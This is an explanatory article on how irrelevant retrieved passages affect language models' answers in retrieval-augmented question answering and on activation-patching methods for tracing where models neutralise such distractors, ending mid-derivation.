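# Where language models neutralise distractor passages: causal tracing in retrieval-augmented question answering

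## What is a distractor passage, and how much harm does it do?

Retrieval-augmented question answering combines a language model with a search system called a retriever. The retriever searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, and returns the passages that best match a question. A program puts the passages and the question into a prompt, which the model uses to write its answer. This gives the model access to recent facts, and to facts about rare subjects, that it did not learn in training.

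A distractor passage is a passage in the prompt that does not contain the answer to the question. The gold passage is the one that contains the correct answer. A distractor often leaves the model's answer unchanged, and this outcome is called neutralisation, regardless of what happened inside the model to cause it.

In an invented example, a prompt contains two passages. One says that Ruth Varga designed the Halden Observatory, and the other says that Otto Lindqvist designed the Halden Library. The question is who designed the Halden Observatory. The people and buildings don't exist, so the model has no parametric knowledge of them (knowledge stored during training) and has to take the answer from the gold passage, the one about the Observatory. The Library passage is a distractor. It says nothing false, but it repeats most of the question's words and contains the right type of answer, a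 designer's name.

### Why irrelevant passages reach the prompt

A retriever ranks passages by their resemblance to the question, and a passage can resemble the question without answering it. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrievers compare numerical summaries of the passage and the question. Either method would probably rank the Library passage high for a question about the Observatory.

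In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-13B who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly without retrieval, but incorrectly when the prompt included a passage about an actor named Jason who plays a character called Cooper. Across five question sets, even the top Google result lowered the model's accuracy on two, and a passage retrieved for a different question lowered it on all five.

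Better search does not solve the problem. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found that irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking mislead models more than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's first results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five positions even more misleading. They argue that an irrelevant passage ranked highly by both search stages is also likely to mislead the model that writes the answer. The comparison covers only irrelevant passages, so it does not show that reranking hurts overall. A reranker can also move the gold passage up.

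### Five kinds of context

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts context into five kinds by its relation to the question. In all of the paper's examples, the context comes before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind | Relation to the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Contains the correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." |
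| Counterfactual | States a false answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
| Related | States the same kind of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Irrelevant | Makes a coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." |
| Random | Consists of an arbitrary word or short string | "Calculator." |

A distractor can be related, irrelevant or random context, and the Halden Library passage is related context. A counterfactual passage should be treated separately because it answers the user's question. A model that repeats "Munich" has followed its source, while one that answers "Paris" has confused two countries.

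Papers use these labels differently. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses "counterfactual prompt" for a false statement about a different subject, such as "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece. Under the definitions in the table, that statement is a related distractor that happens to be false.

Distractors can also help. Given only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the language of Russia preceded the prompt, the model's top candidates included "Spanish". Niu and colleagues conclude that a related sentence can make clear what sort of answer is expected. In the Germany example, too, the sentence about France raised the model's score for "Berlin", and the sentence about computers lowered it.

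### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. All the models discussed here are transformers, a type of network that keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at every position. At first, this vector represents little more than the token itself. The network's layers, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32, then run in sequence, and each adds its output to the vector at every position. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding something that cancels it.

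Each layer has two kinds of component. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and adds information derived from what is already there. At the word "Germany", for instance, MLPs add information associated with the country. Attention heads, of which a layer has several dozen in models of this size, carry information from one position to another. For each position *i*, a head computes a score for each position *j* that it can draw on, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum:

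z(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

α(i,j) = exp z(i,j) / Σ exp z(i,l), summing over all available positions *l*

o(i) = Σ α(i,j) v(j), summing over all available positions *j*

The query q, the key k and the value v are vectors that the head computes from the residual stream with learned matrices, and d is the dimension of the key vector. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it reads there. A final matrix converts o(i) into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position *i*. The softmax makes the weights sum to one, so any weight that a head gives to the Library passage is weight it can't give to the Observatory passage.

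The available positions are only *i* itself and those before it, so a token can read earlier tokens and never later ones. This matters a good deal for distractors. In the Halden prompt the passages come before the question, and the vectors at "Otto Lindqvist" come out the same whether the question is about the Observatory, the Library or the weather. Nothing at those positions can mark the Library passage as irrelevant to a question that has not yet appeared. Any selection between the passages has to take place later, at the tokens of the question or at the final position, the last token of the prompt. (With the question placed first, the restriction falls away.)

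After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If "Ruth" and "Otto" are single tokens, the answer to the Halden question depends on which of the two has the higher logit.

### How much accuracy distractors cost

Amiraz and colleagues treat distraction as a matter of degree. They show a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to answer from the passage or else to give a fixed "no response" reply. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is then

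DE(q, p) = 1 − P(no response | q, p).

A score near 1 means the model almost always produces an answer even though the passage doesn't contain one. But a model also gets a high score if it ignores the instruction and answers correctly from parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues respond that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that answering from memory would affect all of those passages alike. Their accuracy test is better evidence because it checks whether the score predicts harm when the gold passage is also present.

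The test used questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and put the gold passage in the prompt alone, with a weak distractor (score below 0.2), or with a hard one (above 0.8). Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.6% with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 73.9% with a hard one. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.1%, 80.1% and 75.2%. Across seven models, adding one hard distractor lowered scores by roughly 6 to 11 points.

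Some of those passages are close to counterfactual context. The pool included generated texts that name a wrong answer while denying or hedging it. One states that many people wrongly believe a Willie Nelson song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer even though the gold passage named the right one. The same text scored 1.00 for distracting effect on Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. A passage that strongly distracts one model can therefore be harmless to another, although the models largely agree on which passages are more distracting.

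Adding a passage also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might do the damage. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by comparing prompts that all contain 20 snippets of about 50 words, one of them gold. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the top BM25 results that did not contain the answer. The control condition replaced 15 of those 19 with snippets from far down the ranking that also did not contain the answer.

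The small model Phi-2 gave an exactly matching answer to 52.5% of questions with the gold snippet alone, 24.5% in the hard condition and 30.5% in the control. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5%, though its gain from the hard condition to the control is within statistical noise. On looser measures, such as whether the right answer appears anywhere in the output, both models did clearly better in the control than in the hard condition (by 7 and 9 points). Competition between passages therefore does harm of its own. The amount is uncertain because four strong competitors stayed in the control prompts and the effect nearly vanished for Qwen with 80-word snippets.

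In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) examined what makes a passage a strong competitor. They gave models 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked for a value that only one record contained. They kept the length fixed and varied the other 299 records.

| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
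|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 100% | 100% |
| Same domain, different attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different entity | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Entity sharing a surname with the right one | 100% | 98.3% |

Records with the same sentence pattern did more damage than records with similar names, but only the 11-point drop for Claude is statistically significant. The results for a third model, Gemma 3, are nearly useless because its server rejected 96% of the calls. The Halden Library passage shares both the sentence pattern and part of the name.

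### Steep losses at the start

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tests how the harm grows with the share of hard distractors. Each prompt had a fixed length and contained one gold passage, some hard distractors, and repeated filler about green grass and blue sky. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25 retrieved for the question, excluding any that contained the answer. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions per cell.

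| Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 30.5% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the total loss occurs as the share of hard distractors rises from 0 to 10%, compared with 10% if the decline were linear. (The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but the figures for that model give 63%.) Passages were 100–150 tokens long, so even a 10% share of such a prompt is about a hundred passages. At 4,000 tokens, closer to the length of an ordinary retrieval prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% with no hard distractors and 82.5% when every passage except the gold one was a hard distractor.

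Gao and colleagues derive the shape of the curve from the softmax. If p is the share of hard distractors, the attention weight on the gold passage is approximately

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a is the combined pull of a context made up entirely of filler, b that of a context made up entirely of hard distractors, and c that of the question and instructions, all relative to the gold passage. When b is much larger than a, the weight drops fast at first and then levels off. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that attend most to gold passages, they measured an average gap of 5.83 between the attention scores of hard distractors and filler. Since e^5.83 is about 340, one hard token counts for as much in the denominator as 340 filler tokens, and a 10% share of hard distractors makes up some 97% of the distractors' total pull.

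The derivation fits the curve but does not establish that lost attention causes the lost accuracy. Sharpening the softmax at inference should favour the gold passage, but accuracy fell when Gao and colleagues tried it. They attribute the drop to the model having learned its weights under the normal softmax setting.

Distractors can also harm larger models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3% without distractors on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Its score fell to 85.0% with a random document added and to 37.4% with a hard distractor. On another question set, SealQA, the same model's scores hardly changed (65.6%, 65.1% and 64.0%). A language model wrote the hard distractors, and the paper's filtering step removed passages that helped but may have left in passages that state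 a false answer. The drop on MuSiQue may therefore include some counterfactual harm.

### What accuracy leaves out

All these tests count wrong answers, but in most of them more than half of the answers stayed correct. In the test by Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.9% of the questions correctly with a hard distractor in the prompt and 80.6% without one. Accuracy scores don't measure any effect the distractor had on the model when its answer stayed correct.

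Even when a distractor passage doesn't change a model's answer, it usually changes the probabilities the model gives to other tokens. Niu and colleagues compared the token probabilities of five models with and without a short context before the question. Tokens that appeared in the context became more probable, even when the context was a single random word. They call this contextual entrainment. The tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply these by 10 to 100. A wrong name could therefore rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 while the model's top answer stayed the same.

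Suppose the model answers "Ruth Varga" with the Library passage in its prompt. The name Lindqvist may not have influenced any later position, or it may have reached the final position and raised the logit for "Otto", but the support for "Ruth" was stronger. Every test above would score these two cases the same, so a correct answer doesn't show which one occurred.

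## How does activation patching locate where a passage matters?

Activation patching is a way to find where in a model's layers a distractor gains or loses influence. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Causal tracing repeats this over layers and token positions to map where a piece of the prompt matters.

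*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Its prompts were single sentences. Retrieval prompts are hundreds of tokens long, and adding a distractor lengthens them further, which makes two runs harder to compare.

### Clean run, distractor run, patched run

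For the Halden example, the experimenter writes two prompts, each containing the gold passage about the Observatory, followed by a second passage and the question. The second passage is the distractor about the Library in one prompt and harmless text with the same number of tokens in the other. Suppose the model answers with a surname and each surname is a single token.

1. Clean run: run the model on the prompt with the harmless text. Save the residual stream at every layer and position, and record the logits for "Varga" and "Lindqvist".
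2. Distractor run: run the model on the prompt with the Library passage and record the same two logits.
3. Patched run: run the distractor prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the residual stream with the vector saved from the same place in the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual, then record the two logits.
4. Repeat the patched run for every other layer and position.

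With 32 layers and a 300-token prompt, patching every layer at every position takes 9,600 runs for a single question. Researchers often reduce the number of runs by patching groups of positions together, or by using attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the score for the correct answer minus the score for the distractor's answer:

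LD = logit(Varga) − logit(Lindqvist)

The total effect of the distractor is the drop in this difference between the two unpatched runs:

TE = LD(clean) − LD(distractor)

The indirect effect through layer *l* and position *i* is the part that a patch there restores, and recovery expresses it as a share of the total:

IE(l,i) = LD(patched at l,i) − LD(distractor)

recovery(l,i) = IE(l,i) / TE

Meng and colleagues defined both effects using the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference. Across 1,000 facts, corrupting the subject of the sentence lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 state at the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 points, or about 47% of the loss.

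### The Halden example in numbers

The figures below are invented.

| Run | Varga | Lindqvist | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | – |
| Distractor | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Patch "Lindqvist" token, layer 5 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 90% |
| Patch "Lindqvist" token, layer 20 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 5% |
| Patch final position, layer 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 80% |

The distractor lowers the logit difference from 6 to 2, a total effect of 4. At layer 5, nearly all of that effect depends on the vector at the passage's name token. Replacing this vector removes the name before attention has copied it to most later positions. At layer 20, the same replacement recovers only 5% of the effect, while a patch at the final position recovers 80%. Most of the distractor's influence has therefore moved from the name token to the final position between the two layers. Some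 of the remaining effect may be carried by the question's tokens, which the final position can still attend to after layer 20.

The recoveries don't add up to 100% because patches at two points on the same route can undo the same influence. A high recovery at the final position is weak evidence of what happens in that layer, because the vector at layer 20, for example, already includes whatever the earlier layers contributed there. After the last layer, a patch at the final position always recovers 100%, since the model computes its logits from that vector alone. Meng and colleagues therefore called the strong effects they found at the last token in late layers unsurprising.

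"Varga" has the higher score in both unpatched runs, so the Library passage is neutralised even though it removed two thirds of the logit difference. Patching can trace this kind of influence if the drop is large enough, because recovery is measured as a fraction of the drop. If the distractor had lowered the logit difference by only 0.1, a patch that raised it by 0.2 would count as 200% recovery. Researchers therefore tend to select cases with a clear loss. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) kept only facts for which the corruption had a large enough effect, which meant scanning 390 facts for one model and 581 for another to obtain 256 usable ones for each. A similar filter on distractors would discard the passages that the model ignored most completely.

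### Why the two scores need separate reporting

In the Halden example, the logit difference falls by 4 because "Varga" drops 1 point and "Lindqvist" rises 3. The patch at the final position reverses most of both changes. Another patch could give the same logit difference of 5.2, and the same 80% recovery, by leaving "Varga" at 6.0 and "Lindqvist" at 0.8. But "Varga" would then be 2 points lower than in the distractor run, and a third word might be the model's top answer.

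Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive. A corrupted model often gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that logit and improve the logit difference. They recommend also checking each answer's logit or log-probability. Raw logits need some care because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the output, and centring them on zero helps.

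Lu and colleagues' patch raised the logit difference between the true and false answers by 0.463 on average. Most of this gain came from a 0.394 rise in the true answer's logit, and the rest came from a 0.069 fall in the false answer's. Even so, the true answer did not become the model's top choice in any of the 128 test cases.

Probability is a riskier measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Two attention heads lower the score of the correct name, but the probability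 measure missed one of them. The correct name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The logit difference detected both heads. A distractor that drives the right answer's probability close to zero would cause the same problem.

### Noise or a meaningful swap

Meng and colleagues made their corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of ordinary token vectors. Noise works on any prompt and leaves the length unchanged. The alternative is to swap the key tokens for similar ones, for example by changing "the Eiffel Tower" to "the Colosseum".

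Zhang and Nanda compared noise and swaps on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching the MLPs gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise and a much weaker one with swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise produces internal states unlike any that arose in training, and they found some evidence for this in the sentences about John and Mary. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. A swap kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles, while noise split the attention between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the heads that steer the copying heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever the tokens can be aligned.

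A swap also lets the experimenter choose what to trace, since patching only detects differences between the two prompts. In the Halden example, changing "Lindqvist" to another surname traces the identity of the name. Any attention the Library passage draws away from the gold passage will probably be similar in both runs, so the trace will miss it. Changing "Halden Library" to "Marsh Bridge" while keeping Lindqvist traces the passage's resemblance to the question. Replacing the whole passage traces both, along with differences in topic and style.

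Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, replaced whole passages because they thought changing a few words would not be enough to make a relevant document irrelevant. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a document answered a query, and compared runs on a relevant document and an irrelevant one retrieved by BM25. They measured the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", so the experiment traces the model's judgement of relevance. A passage that the model judges irrelevant when asked might still affect its answer to a question.

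Which tokens are corrupted can change the result substantially. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in their sentences, they detected at most one of three heads known to copy the answer. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes when exploring a model and a wide range of changes when confirming a hypothesis.

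### Clean into distractor, or distractor into clean

The procedure above inserts clean states into the distractor run. A large recovery shows that the inserted state is sufficient to restore the clean scores with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The reverse procedure inserts states from the distractor run into the clean run. If the logit difference falls, the clean state was necessary to keep the clean scores.

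Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching aren't symmetric. For example, if two heads carry the distractor's influence to the final position, the results depend on whether one head alone is enough to harm the answer.

| How the harm arises | Insert one head's clean output into the distractor run | Insert one head's distractor output into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head alone is enough | No recovery, because the other head still does the harm | Full harm |
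| Both heads must act together | Full recovery | No harm, because the other head is still clean |

An experiment that patches in only one direction would miss both heads in one of these situations. In the table's case of two redundant heads, each head carries the name "Lindqvist", yet restoring either one does not change the output. An unchanged output is therefore not a safe sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, treats it as one.

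Patching in both directions is a stricter test than patching in one. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model answers a question itself or gives up points to consult an expert. The researchers patched between prompts that stated different score losses or described them differently. Only 18 of 36 comparisons produced significant shifts as predicted in both patching directions.

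### Which component, and how many layers

Patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has accumulated at one position up to that layer, while patching an attention head or an MLP replaces only what that component adds. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving to finer units once it's clear which layers and positions matter.

For the facts that Meng and colleagues traced, patching MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the correct answer's probability by up to 6.6 points, while patching attention outputs there raised it by up to 1.6. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), however, reports that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at this token in newer models based on Qwen. Park and Jo (2026) traced Qwen2.5-7B in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* and found that the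 main effect was in the MLPs and that attention contributed less.

Smaller units are not always the right ones to patch. Lu and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small networks called experts. In Qwen3-30B, restoring a whole expert layer raised the logit difference by 0.901, and a single expert accounted for about half of that. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse than other active experts in its layer, and the effect seemed to come jointly from the pair of experts that received the token.

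Patching one layer at a time can give effects too small to see, so many papers restore a window of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with summing the effects of single-layer patches. In GPT-2 XL, joint patches of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch may block corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak from a five-layer window is therefore evidence about the whole window rather than its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

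### When the distractor makes the prompt longer

Patching needs positions that correspond in the two prompts, but using the same prompt with and without the distractor misaligns them. If the Library passage has 40 tokens and comes before the question, every question token sits 40 places later in the distractor run. Copying the activation at position 100 to position 100 in the distractor run could then put part of the question into the middle of the passage.

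Equal-length swaps solve this problem by replacing the distractor with another passage that has the same number of tokens. Liu and colleagues cut both documents to the length of the shorter one, which risks removing the part that made a document relevant. With a swap, the total effect also becomes a measure of how much more harm the distractor does than its replacement. If the replacement also names a designer, the trace won't show any harm that the two passages share.

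Filler text comes closer to a comparison with no passage at all. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used it to study a small retriever in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they added the word "snowfall" to the end of one copy of a document and a filler token such as "a" to the other, so both copies had the same length and the original words kept their positions. One filler token probably has little effect, but forty make strange text that the model may process in unusual ways. Filler also slightly disturbs the clean run, because it takes up attention and, through contextual entrainment, makes the model more likely to output the filler's words.

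A third remedy is to leave the lengths unequal and patch only the positions that both prompts share, matching them by role. You et al. did this with the last token of the stated cost and the final position of the prompt. In the Halden prompts, the experimenter could match each token of the question and the final position. Tokens before the distractor also appear in both prompts, but patching them changes nothing because they can't attend to later tokens, so their states are identical in the two runs. The distractor's tokens have no counterpart and drop out of the map, so it can show where the influence arrives but not where it comes from. The patched vectors also come from a shorter prompt, so a patch may carry over differences in position along with the absence of the distractor.

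### Attention knockout

Attention knockout avoids the alignment problem because it needs only one prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". To stop position *i* from reading position *j* in a given layer, the experimenter sets the attention score to minus infinity in every head of that layer before the softmax:

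z(i,j) = −∞, so α(i,j) = 0

Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens, using windows of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the probability of the model's correct prediction by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35–45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. They concluded that information about what is being asked reaches the last position before information about the subject itself.

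Knockout tests where information travels, while causal tracing tests where it is located. If blocking the final position from reading the Library passage in layers 10 to 14 raises the logit difference, direct reading in those layers contributed to the harm. If the logit difference doesn't change, the name may have reached the final position before layer 10, or it may have travelled through the question's tokens, which the final position could still read.

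The experimenter can also block the indirect routes by stopping every later position from attending to the passage in any layer. This has the same effect as deleting the passage, except that the remaining tokens keep their positions, so it provides a clean run of the right length without filler.

Knockout also increases a head's attention to the positions that aren't blocked, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight among them. If a head gave 40% of its attention to the Library passage, blocking the passage multiplies all its other weights by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The logit difference may therefore rise because the name "Lindqvist" no longer gets through, or because the head now attends more to the gold passage. The separate scores for the two names give a hint, since a fall for "Lindqvist" fits the first explanation and a rise for "Varga" fits the second.

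### Path patching

Patching a component affects everything that comes after it, while path patching limits the effect to chosen connections. If head A, at a token of the question, affects the answer, it might do so by causing head B to attend to the Library passage, or by a route that doesn't involve B. An ordinary patch to A gives the same result in either case.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the source of the sentences about John and Mary, sets out the procedure. Its steps, for the path from A to B in the Halden example, are:

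1. Save the activations from the clean run and the distractor run.
2. Rerun the distractor prompt with A's clean output inserted and all the other attention heads fixed at their distractor-run values. Let the MLPs between A and B recompute, and save the input that B now receives.
3. Run the distractor prompt once more, changing only B's input to the saved version. Let everything after B compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

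If the logit difference recovers, A's influence on B matters for the answer. This includes any influence through the MLPs in between, because the procedure lets them recompute. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general way of stating and testing claims about which paths matter.

In a related test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject's last token but held the later MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention modules at their corrupted values instead produced no such contrast. This is better evidence for the role of the middle MLPs than the map alone, because it tests the path through them.

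### Direct logit attribution

The residual stream is a sum, so the logit difference is approximately a sum as well, with one term for each component that writes to the final position. Direct logit attribution calculates these terms. If o(c) is the output of component *c* at the final position, and u is the vector that the model uses to compute a token's logit, then

contribution(c) = o(c) · [u(Varga) − u(Lindqvist)]

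after allowing for the model's final normalisation step. A head with a contribution of −1.5 in the distractor run writes 1.5 points' worth of support for "Lindqvist" over "Varga".

This calculation needs only one run, but it isn't a causal test because it describes the model's computation without intervening on it. It misses components that affect the output only through other components. A layer-8 head that copies "Lindqvist" to a token of the question writes nothing at the final position, so its contribution is zero, yet patching it might recover most of the loss. Removing the head with a contribution of −1.5 might not raise the logit difference by 1.5, because later components may react to the change. The logit lens, which converts a whole intermediate state into token scores, is also descriptive because it doesn't intervene on the computation.

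Activation patching, path patching and attention knockout are causal methods because they change something inside the model and measure the result. They show the effect of that particular change on the prompts tested.

### Basic controls

The simplest control is self-replacement, which overwrites a state with the same state from the same run. The output should not change. If it does, the code is probably patching the wrong place, or numerical error is large enough to matter.

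A second control replaces the patch with a random change of equal size. Some states may be so sensitive that any disturbance moves the answer, and the random change measures how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. You and colleagues used both controls and subtracted the random effect from the patching effect:

adjusted effect = [LD(patched) − LD(unpatched)] − [LD(random) − LD(unpatched)]

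Their own formula uses the model's preference for consulting the expert instead of LD, and averages over questions and two orders of the answer options. In the Halden example, the patch at the final position raises the logit difference from 2.0 to 5.2. If a random change of equal size raised it to 2.3, the adjusted effect would be 3.2 − 0.3 = 2.9, or about 73% of the total effect.

Random changes can't rule out that any clean state would help, whatever question it came from. Lu and colleagues tested this by patching in states from other facts. The mean gain was 0.463 with the matching fact and −0.032 with a mismatched one, so the patch carried something specific to the fact. The equivalent test for distractors would patch in a clean state from a prompt about a different building and designer.

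Searching hundreds of layers and positions for the largest effect will also find some effects that are large by chance. Lu and colleagues chose their layers on 128 facts and measured the effects on another 128. In Mixtral, layer 19 had the largest effect in the search, but layer 21 had a slightly larger effect on the new facts (0.496 against 0.457). They therefore describe layer 19 as part of a broader band.

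Some zeros on the map come from the model's design. In any transformer, a patch at the "Lindqvist" token after the last layer can't affect the answer, because no later layer reads it. In some models this happens much earlier. You et al. note that the last 18 of Gemma-4-E4B's 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. From layer 23 on, later computation reads only the state at the final position, so a trace of the Library passage's tokens would drop to zero there even if the passage had changed the answer.

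## What would show that a model has neutralised a distractor?

If a model answers "Varga" to the Halden question by the same margin with or without the Library passage in its prompt, it has by definition neutralised the distractor. At least four different processes inside the model could produce that result, and the usual patching map looks much the same for all of them.

### Four routes to an unchanged answer

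1. Never read: the tokens after the passage take almost nothing from it. The softmax gives every available position some weight, so in practice the weights are too small to matter or the value vectors carry nothing about the name.
2. Stopped at the question: the question's tokens read the passage and their vectors change, but no head passes the change on to the final position.
3. Cancelled: support for "Lindqvist" reaches the final position, and a later head or MLP writes the opposite.
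4. No bearing on the choice: something from the passage reaches the final position and stays there without favouring either name. It might be the general topic of buildings, or something that raises both names equally.

A model can combine these routes, since one head may pass the name on while the others don't attend to it. Cancelling a distractor is less safe than having no later token read it, because a cancelled distractor does harm whenever the cancelling component fails.

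The table lists the results expected under each route when a patch copies states from the distractor run into the clean run. "Early" means before any later token has read the passage. For the passage's tokens, "late" means after later tokens have finished reading them. For the question's tokens and the final position, "late" means after they have taken in any information they will get from the passage, but before any cancellation.

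| Patched positions | Never read | Stopped at the question | Cancelled | No bearing on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, early | No later state changes | Question states change, final position doesn't | Final position changes, then later components undo the change | Final position changes, logit difference doesn't |
| Passage, late | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Question or final position, early | No change | No change | No change | No change |
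| Question, late | No change (same states in both runs) | Final position doesn't change | "Lindqvist" can rise if the name travels through the question | Other words' scores may change |
| Final position, late | No change (same states in both runs) | No change (same states in both runs) | "Lindqvist" can rise if the cancelling component needs to look back at the passage | Other words' scores may change |

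The logit difference can change in only two of the twenty cells, and only under certain conditions. Patching all of the passage's tokens at the earliest layer recreates the distractor run, which has the same logit difference as the clean run when the distractor is neutralised. A blank map is therefore consistent with all four routes. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to compare the intermediate states at the question's tokens and the final position between the two runs. These states will never match exactly, because any change of text alters them a little, so a sensible baseline is the difference between the states produced by two harmless texts.

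If the clean prompt never mentions Lindqvist and the late patch at the final position raises that name's score, the name probably came with the patched vector. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which examines how models retrieve items from a prompt, uses the same reasoning to find the layer by which retrieval has happened. In Gemma-4 2B, patches at layer 30 or later carried over the complete answer. Layer 29 is one of the model's global layers, which make up a fifth of the total. The other layers attend only to nearby tokens, so information from a distant passage can move directly to the final position only at the global layers.

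The reverse patch is a more specific test for one kind of cancellation, in which the cancelling head attends to "Lindqvist" in the passage. If the experimenter puts clean states at the passage's positions late in the distractor run, the head no longer has "Lindqvist" to attend to, and the logit difference falls. Removing the distractor would then make the answer worse, which we would not expect under the other three routes.

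### Screening off

An internal state screens off a passage if the passage has no further effect on the answer once that state is held fixed. To make this exact, let Y(x) be the output when the passage is text x and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Let c be the harmless text, d the distractor, and S any set of internal states. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow the notation do(S = s) from causal inference for an intervention that sets S to the value s. Then S screens off the passage from Y if

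Y(c | do(S = s)) = Y(d | do(S = s))

for every value s under consideration. Patching experiments usually test two values, the ones that S takes in the clean run and in the distractor run. With the clean value, the left side is just the clean run, so the equation requires the patch to restore the clean output completely. With the distractor value, inserting S into the clean run must reproduce the distractor run's output. In practice, researchers have to accept approximate equality.

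In a standard decoder, the type of transformer described so far, one version of this result is true automatically. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) sets out the computation in a form that makes the reason easy to see:

h(i, l+1) = h(i, l) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)
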